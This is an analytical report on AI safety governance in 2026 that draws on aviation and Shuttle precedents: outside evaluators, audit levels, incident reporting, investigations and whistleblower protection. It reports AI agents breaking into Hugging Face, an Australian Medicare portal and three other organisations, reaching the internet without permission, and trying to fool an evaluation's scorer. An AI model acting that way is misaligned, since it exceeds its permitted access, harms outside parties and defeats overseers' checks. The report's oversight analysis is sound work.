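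The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

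These terms appear to have required some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared reviewers would reveal their trade secrets.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

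Anthropic compared the top tier to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Evaluators in that tier similarly get desks and laptops, but METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can justify. It runs from audits that rely heavily on what a company provides to audits that could detect deliberate deception.

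| Level | What the audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
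| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Placing the 2026 arrangements on this scale takes some judgement. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because the team can examine incidents and practices across the company and does not depend on selected contacts. OpenAI's pilots look like AAL-1 with parts of AAL-2. The assessors see raw reasoning and training records that outsiders rarely get, but each studies a narrow question using material OpenAI has approved. Together, the four would not amount to a company-level audit unless somebody combined their findings. Boeing's subsystem analyses for the Shuttle had the same weakness.

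Even with full access, evaluators may also lack the means to provide much higher assurance. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor who depends on unreliable tools to read the records cannot rule out deception by the company, let alone by a model.

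Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a finding about how OpenAI monitors its agents would expire when the company replaced the monitor. This would stop a company from citing an old audit for a new system, as Boeing cited the tanker.

Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of AI audits and list model-focused auditing among the field's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Auditing the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues propose, addresses part of this criticism, but nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent accidents at AI developers. Several contributors to the Brundage paper work at organisations that do assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

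### Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess

The main objection to embedded evaluation is that evaluators depend on developers for access, staff and often money. They are better off than Boeing's delegates in one respect, because the delegates' own managers could affect their pay. But delegates can hold up an aircraft by refusing to sign, and evaluators have no comparable power over a model's release.

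Suppose an audit firm earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the report costs the firm about $10 million in expected fees. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its assessments, but it could still lose the access its work depends on. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers provide access and free use of their models, which METR also uses for research and engineering.

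Unpaid work is also hard to expand. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, far more than non-profits could easily raise from donors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

| Who pays | What it improves | What remains |
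|---|---|---|
| The developer, which also picks the evaluator | Money is available quickly | The evaluator depends on the developer for fees, renewal and access |
| Donors | No fees to lose | Access still depends on the developer, and donors may lose interest |
| All developers, through a levy that a separate body spends | No developer can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee | Access, unless the body's rules or the law require it |
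| A government agency | The law can require access | The agency needs enough money and expertise |

The levy looks the most promising, provided that the separate body also assigns the evaluators. The Aerospace Corporation has a similar arrangement, with funding from the government instead of the rocket makers. In US financial auditing, listed companies pay their own auditors, but a levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects those auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

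Staffing is a less obvious source of dependence. Few people can do this work, and many of them could earn more at the company they are assessing. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These rules will make recruitment harder, but an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to soften criticism of it.

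Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a different worry, that evaluators could be independent and well informed but still have no influence on what the developer does. Apollo proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims, which would at least make it obvious when a developer went ahead despite a refuted claim. A developer could go further and make the evaluator's finding a condition in its own readiness review.

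### The planned standards authority and the law

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), citing The Information, reported in September that the three companies planned to jointly create an independent Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and might assess models itself.

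Common benchmarks would make it harder for a developer to choose the most lenient evaluator, or to offer each one different terms. But if the authority only measures companies against their own promises, a company can still pass by promising little. Meta and Nvidia oppose this approach and want each company to take responsibility for its own products. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing, modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such backing could help bring in companies that would not join voluntarily.

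US law so far does little to guarantee access for outside evaluators, and the White House accord is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. California's registry of AI auditors identifies who the auditors are and can expose those who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but it cannot by itself make developers give good auditors access.

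Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. A legally required audit is harder to cancel after a bad report, but the developer may still influence the result if it can choose the auditor and limit what the auditor sees. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

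Auditors with a legal mandate would also need expert staff. The FAA had the legal power to demand Boeing's documents on MCAS and to refuse to certify the MAX, but it reviewed the software in detail only after the first crash. Auditors in Illinois will need the right to see a developer's training records and enough staff who can spot inconsistencies in them.

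## Incident reporting, investigation and protection for dissent

Auditors rely on records, but a problem can't be recorded until somebody notices it. Pilots, mechanics and engineers usually notice first, but reporting a problem can mean admitting a mistake or contradicting a manager. Aviation authorities have spent decades making it safer to speak up. AI developers had much less to build on in 2026, when their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training.

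### What happens to a pilot's near-miss report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at TWA.

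The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots did not want to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, with FAA funding. NASA knows aviation but does not license pilots or regulate airlines, so pilots had less to fear from it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and passes close to another aircraft. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles the report in four steps:

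1. The pilot describes the event to NASA, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read the report and may phone the pilot. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot. It also removes any details from the report that could identify the people involved.
4. The anonymous report goes into a public database.

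The strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This applies only if the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the pilot's name attached.

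A simple model shows why immunity can be worth its cost. Suppose a certain mistake leads to an accident with probability $q$ and otherwise to a near miss, and that pilots report a fraction $r$ of near misses. The chance that at least one report arrives before the first accident is

$$\frac{r(1-q)}{q + r(1-q)}$$

In an invented example, one mistake in 100 causes an accident and the rest are near misses. If pilots report 5% of the near misses, the chance of at least one report before the first accident is about 83%. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 33%. A report only helps if somebody acts on it.

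### From reports to fewer accidents

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which US officials and the airline industry formed in 1997, decides what to do about many of these hazards. ASRS reports reach it through a data-sharing programme that the FAA launched in 2007 and the non-profit MITRE runs. MITRE's analysts combine these reports with flight data and employees' reports to their own airlines. CAST looks for patterns, agrees on remedies such as new training or cockpit warnings, and checks whether the risk falls.

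CAST set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and claims a reduction of 83% by 2008. Near-miss reports probably account for only a small part of that. CAST chose its early remedies mainly by studying past accidents, and the data-sharing programme began near the end of the period. Aircraft and navigation equipment were also improving. Fatal crashes are so rare that one large accident in the first or last year could change the percentage considerably.

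The system can also collect warnings without anyone acting on them. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about once every two weeks. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

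### Why accident investigators do not regulate or assign liability

The NTSB could criticise the FAA for this because it is not part of the FAA. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in a 1974 law. An investigator may have to conclude that the regulator approved a bad design or ignored a warning, and even honest people would find this difficult if their own agency had made the decision.

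The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot change a rule or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days and may reject. This limit helps the investigators because they never have to defend a regulation they wrote.

Accident investigators also keep their work separate from lawsuits. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Witnesses are more likely to admit a mistake when the investigator is not trying to prove that they owe damages. US law therefore bars litigants from using the NTSB's conclusions in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to build their own cases.

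The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because they know their aircraft best. They can contribute engineers to the fact-finding but not lawyers, and they do not take part in deciding the cause. They also cannot publish what they learn without permission. In June 2024 Boeing told journalists unpublished details of the door plug investigation, so the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering.

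### Missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was responsible for isolating its agents because it ran the test environment from which they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the messages or see their significance |
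| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity on the same service | They stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

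The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had carried out the attack.

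The decision on June 27 is the hardest to judge fairly. An evaluation of hacking skills is bound to set off security alarms, so the on-call staff had an innocent explanation for them. They may also not have known what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI had plenty of warnings, but the people who could have stopped the evaluation did not have all of them. The Shuttle managers who never saw the worried e-mails about Columbia's wing were in a similar position.

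OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also building a system to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. These changes are sensible, and the need for them suggests that responsibility had been unclear. The company estimates that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and someone with the authority to stop the run would still have had to act on the page.

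### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack, with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, and published its report on August 26, the same day as theirs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions about the agents. One of them, which OpenAI suggested, was whether the evaluation's design contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The agreement between METR and OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore could not say whether the June 27 decision was reasonable or whether the new escalation rules would work. It did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check the report's claims.

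Even this narrow inquiry reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

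OpenAI cooperated well in some respects. It had planned for the researchers to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR states that its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR also discloses that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An NTSB investigator does not face this problem, because an airline cannot exclude the NTSB from the investigation of its next accident.

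### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's next disclosure took much longer. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed chronology of the breach, based on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on November 23.

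| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI documenting it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From OpenAI documenting it to its first e-mail | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the e-mail to the prime minister's office hearing of it | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so some of the first delay is understandable. The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that the company should have told the government sooner, even with partial information.

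The company then sent its warning to the agency Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for about 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident "low" impact. On September 19, a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. The agency's head of information security had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

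Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI's slow warning was therefore better than none, which is a reason to design reporting rules that do not punish a company merely for coming forward.

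OpenAI says it will now notify affected organisations immediately and send regular updates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. By the October hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, and the review was costing it more than $500,000 a day.

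### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

The tests involved an environment from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection, and better checks before the tests or closer monitoring during them could have revealed it. The written isolation check in the earlier STPA example is meant to catch this kind of unnoticed connection.

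Anthropic moved quickly once it began looking. It started its review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on July 24 and tried to notify the affected organisations on Monday, July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The delay came before the review. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office criticised the company for leaving the first incident undetected for roughly three months, and doubted that its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the review began only two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

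Occasional spot checks would probably not have caught the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six were part of the incidents. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Developers therefore need automated checks on every run and a person to read the transcripts those checks flag.

Anthropic treated the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which avoids a long argument with Irregular about fault. It promised continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and said it had added tests for the same behaviour.

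### How independent these investigations were

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board is a useful comparison because it was not perfectly independent either. NASA appointed and paid for it, and revised the board's charter after members of Congress complained that the agency had too much control. The board still ended up free to investigate NASA's management and publish its findings.

| Investigation | Who ran it | Scope | Time | Control over publication |
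|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | A 13-member board with more than 120 staff | Physical cause, management, culture and budgets | Nearly seven months | The board |
| Hugging Face, internal | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Technical cause, response and repairs | About five weeks | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, external | Three researchers | Seven questions about the agents | Six days on site | METR, but OpenAI could redact |
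| Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic, working with Irregular | Evaluation runs and their controls | One week to the first report | Anthropic |

The need for speed explains some of the difference. Other developers were running similar evaluations in July, and a seven-month investigation would have left them without a warning until the following year. NASA could ground the Shuttle while the board worked, whereas AI companies resumed much of their work within weeks. An early factual report is therefore valuable, but at least one more should follow.

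The gap in scope is more serious. The Columbia board found the broken wing panel and then asked why managers had accepted foam strikes for 22 years. Nobody outside OpenAI had the same freedom to ask why on-call staff let the June evaluation continue, or whether pressure to finish a model had influenced them. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace misbehaviour back to its origin in training and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks each could take weeks or months. These investigations would still concentrate on the model, so somebody would also have to investigate the managers.

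Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR when it disclosed its incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described the review as planned. By then Anthropic had decided on many of its repairs, so the reviewers could no longer influence those from the start.

### When a developer has to report an incident

No law clearly required a developer to report any of these incidents promptly to a safety authority. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether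 the Hugging Face attack qualifies, but the Medicare breach almost certainly does not.

Aviation reporting rules cover much smaller events, because their purpose is to learn before anyone dies. A rule for AI could require developers to send a short notice within three days whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission. The developer would report what it knew, including which system was involved and whether the activity had stopped, and add the cause later. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement.

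Such a rule should also specify who receives the notice. Australia lost a day and a half because OpenAI e-mailed a general inbox, and the safety institute had to wait more than a week.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. He called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

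The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law through misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*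 (2026).

The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is not a count of confirmed attacks. Lawyers at other developers will notice that a company's disclosures can become evidence against it, and may advise them to write less down.

Aviation law tries to limit this conflict, but the comparison does not give OpenAI a complete defence. ASRS immunity protects individuals who make honest mistakes and excludes accidents. An airline that broke into another company's systems could not avoid a lawsuit by filing a report. A fairer arrangement would protect early reports of near misses and leave courts free to deal with serious harm, using evidence they obtain themselves.

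The proposed fines may matter less than the other remedies. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the fines would total at most $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its review. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the fines.

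### How NASA handles formal dissent

Investigations come too late for the people an accident has harmed, so organisations also need a way for employees to object beforehand. At NASA, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. The two officials who were "no-go" on the 2006 Discovery launch but did not object to the flight took the second option.

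A formal dissent follows the same procedure as at a readiness review. The two sides present their cases together, so the dissenter's manager cannot make the objection sound foolish when summarising it.

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a confidential system for employees who fear using their names to report hazards that the normal channels have failed to resolve. An outside contractor receives the reports and removes the names before NASA's safety staff see them. This works for reports of a loose bolt or a faulty test, but less well for a dispute among five specialists, because the argument itself may reveal who wrote it.

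Challenger also showed how an employer can punish dissent after an accident has proved it right. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, had refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch and later told the Rogers Commission about the engineers' objections. Thiokol took away most of his responsibilities. After pressure from members of Congress, it reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

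### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three former employees and OpenAI disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was the months he had spent raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety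 researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang's warning that employees now know they could be next if they raise concerns.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders write, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the employees described in their public letter. The leaders deny that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and say the company has never dismissed anyone for that.

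Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which might reveal private or sensitive information, and the former employees have a reason to describe their conduct favourably. The two accounts could be partly compatible. An employee might break a confidentiality rule in a conversation with METR that was otherwise part of the job, and a manager who already found the employee difficult might treat the breach more severely.

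Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. OpenAI did not withdraw, and in November it named METR among its assessors. The letter's other concern, about former colleagues, is harder to check because an employee who now avoids a frank conversation with an assessor leaves no record of that decision. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believed their dismissal was already having a chilling effect.

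OpenAI both investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. Its decision would have been more convincing if someone independent of the employees' managers had reviewed the evidence before the dismissals. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which the three had addressed in their letter, could have done this without revealing any secrets.

### What whistleblower law protects

In 2000, the US Congress banned retaliation against airline employees who report safety violations, and in 2020 it extended the protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

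SB 53 uses a similar test for AI developers in California. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors of such reports every quarter. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

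These protections are poorly suited to the October dispute. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so a conversation with its staff may have no protection even if the employee describes a real danger. Korbak's internal warnings have a stronger case for protection, but only if they concerned a risk as severe as the law requires. A warning that monitoring is slowly getting worse might not qualify until the monitoring has become much worse.

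A developer could close part of this gap by contract. Its agreement with an assessor could allow employees to report any safety concern to the assessor, including technical details, and set rules for how the assessor must protect those details. Employees would then know in advance what they may say. The developer could also promise that nobody on a safety team will lose their job within a year of raising a concern unless a board committee has first examined the case. Managers could still dismiss someone who sold secrets to a competitor, but they would have to show the evidence to the committee, whose members do not depend on them.

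## Whether these safeguards work and whether they transfer to AI

Protecting dissenters, paying auditors and holding readiness reviews take time and money, so a developer would want to know whether they prevent accidents. Researchers have tested this most directly for safety management systems, and have found some evidence that these systems reduce ordinary workplace injuries but very little evidence either way about rare disasters.

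### Reviews of safety management systems

Australia made safety management systems compulsory for scheduled airlines in 2009. In 2012 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, published *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012). Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed studies with numerical measures of safety. Of the 2,009 articles found, 37 qualified. Three of these were about aviation. Only 14 of the 37 concerned systems for preventing rare disasters, and the other 23 dealt with injuries at work.

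Most of the studies had weak designs.

| Design | Studies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1 | Did not measure whether safety improved |
| Review of earlier research | 1 | Found only 13 usable papers among more than 4,000 |
| Comparison with a control group over the same period | 17 | Careful companies may be the ones that adopt a system |
| Comparison without such a control group | 2 | Other changes may explain the result |
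| Measurements taken only afterwards | 16 | No baseline |

Of the nineteen studies that used objective measures such as accident rates, fifteen dealt with injuries at work, and most found a benefit. For example, two studies, in manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified system. But researchers disagreed about which parts of a system helped. A study of construction firms credited incident investigations, audits, control of subcontractors and safety incentives, while one of American manufacturers credited hazard identification, follow-up of repairs and health programmes. So a developer can't use this research to choose which parts to adopt.

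Only four studies compared safety management with objective data on disasters. One found that a standard audit of European plants did not predict injuries or leaks. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and major accidents in American industry. A third linked management commitment and health programmes to fewer accidents on British offshore oil platforms. The American result suggests that a developer with few minor policy violations could still be close to a serious accident. Near misses of the same kind as the serious accident, such as an agent reaching the internet and doing nothing there, are probably a better guide to that risk.

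The remaining 18 studies relied on surveys that asked people about both their safety system and their safety record. Someone who likes their employer may rate both highly, which produces a correlation even if the system does nothing.

Thomas concluded that the systems appear to reduce accidents, but that research could not adequately establish this for industries where disasters are rare. He also repeated the old point that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, because what we already know is enough to justify some measures. This is a fair argument for warning other crews about a hazard, but a weaker one for safety cases, since the Nimrod had a safety case that its reviewers did not read properly.

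Later reviews have often had aims other than measuring how many accidents safety management systems prevent. Gilbert (2023), for example, examined 29 publications on American general aviation, which is mostly private flying, and found that pilots had little exposure to these systems. *Safety management system and hazards in the aircraft maintenance industry* (Tyagi, Tripathi and Bouarfa, 2023) also had a different aim, and reviewed research from 2010 to 2022 to catalogue hazards.

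Several investigations have revealed significant problems with how airlines set up and used their safety management systems. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* is looking for common faults. Culture may be part of the explanation. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony carried by openparliament.ca, that a safety management system works only as well as the safety culture behind it. If so, studies that compare companies with and without a system are partly measuring differences in safety culture.

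### Why a clean record proves little

The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, and a longer record can mislead too. If a space programme loses 1% of its flights, the chance that it completes 50 without a loss is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

Organisations usually reform after an accident. Even if its reforms had no effect, this programme would still have a 61% chance of flying 50 safe flights afterwards.

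Comparing loss records before and after a reform doesn't help much in judging whether it worked. If a reform halves the loss rate from 2% to 1% and an analyst compares 50 flights before it with 50 after, the later period will have fewer losses only about 47% of the time, the same number 35% of the time, and more 18% of the time. A useless reform would be followed by fewer losses about 35% of the time, so an improved record is only slightly more likely if the reform worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the analyst would need about 2,300 flights in each period, whereas the Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

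Some industries aim for much lower failure rates. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on knowing how their design works and how it can fail.

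AI developers can measure whether a safeguard works more easily than NASA could, because they can repeat a test far more often than NASA could fly. In Anthropic's review, about one evaluation run in 23,500 was part of a real break-in. A developer could assign some runs at random to a new isolation check and compare them with the rest. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1.1 million runs in each group, and more if incidents cluster. That is feasible for a company such as OpenAI, which has reviewed billions of runs. But such an experiment would only measure the kinds of incident that a developer can survive and notice.

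### Normal accidents and high reliability

Since accident records settle so little, researchers have also studied how organisations handle danger. Two groups of sociologists reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices add complexity and encourage people to take risks. He concluded that society should not build systems with both properties if an accident would be extremely serious.

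The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan illustrates his point about added layers. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never fully recovered.

*High reliability theory* began with organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams. The researchers credited four habits:

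- Leaders give priority to both safety and performance, and everyone agrees on these goals.
- Staff can act on their own in an emergency within a clear chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.
- The organisation learns from near misses, simulations and stories as well as from accidents.
- Equipment and people have backups.

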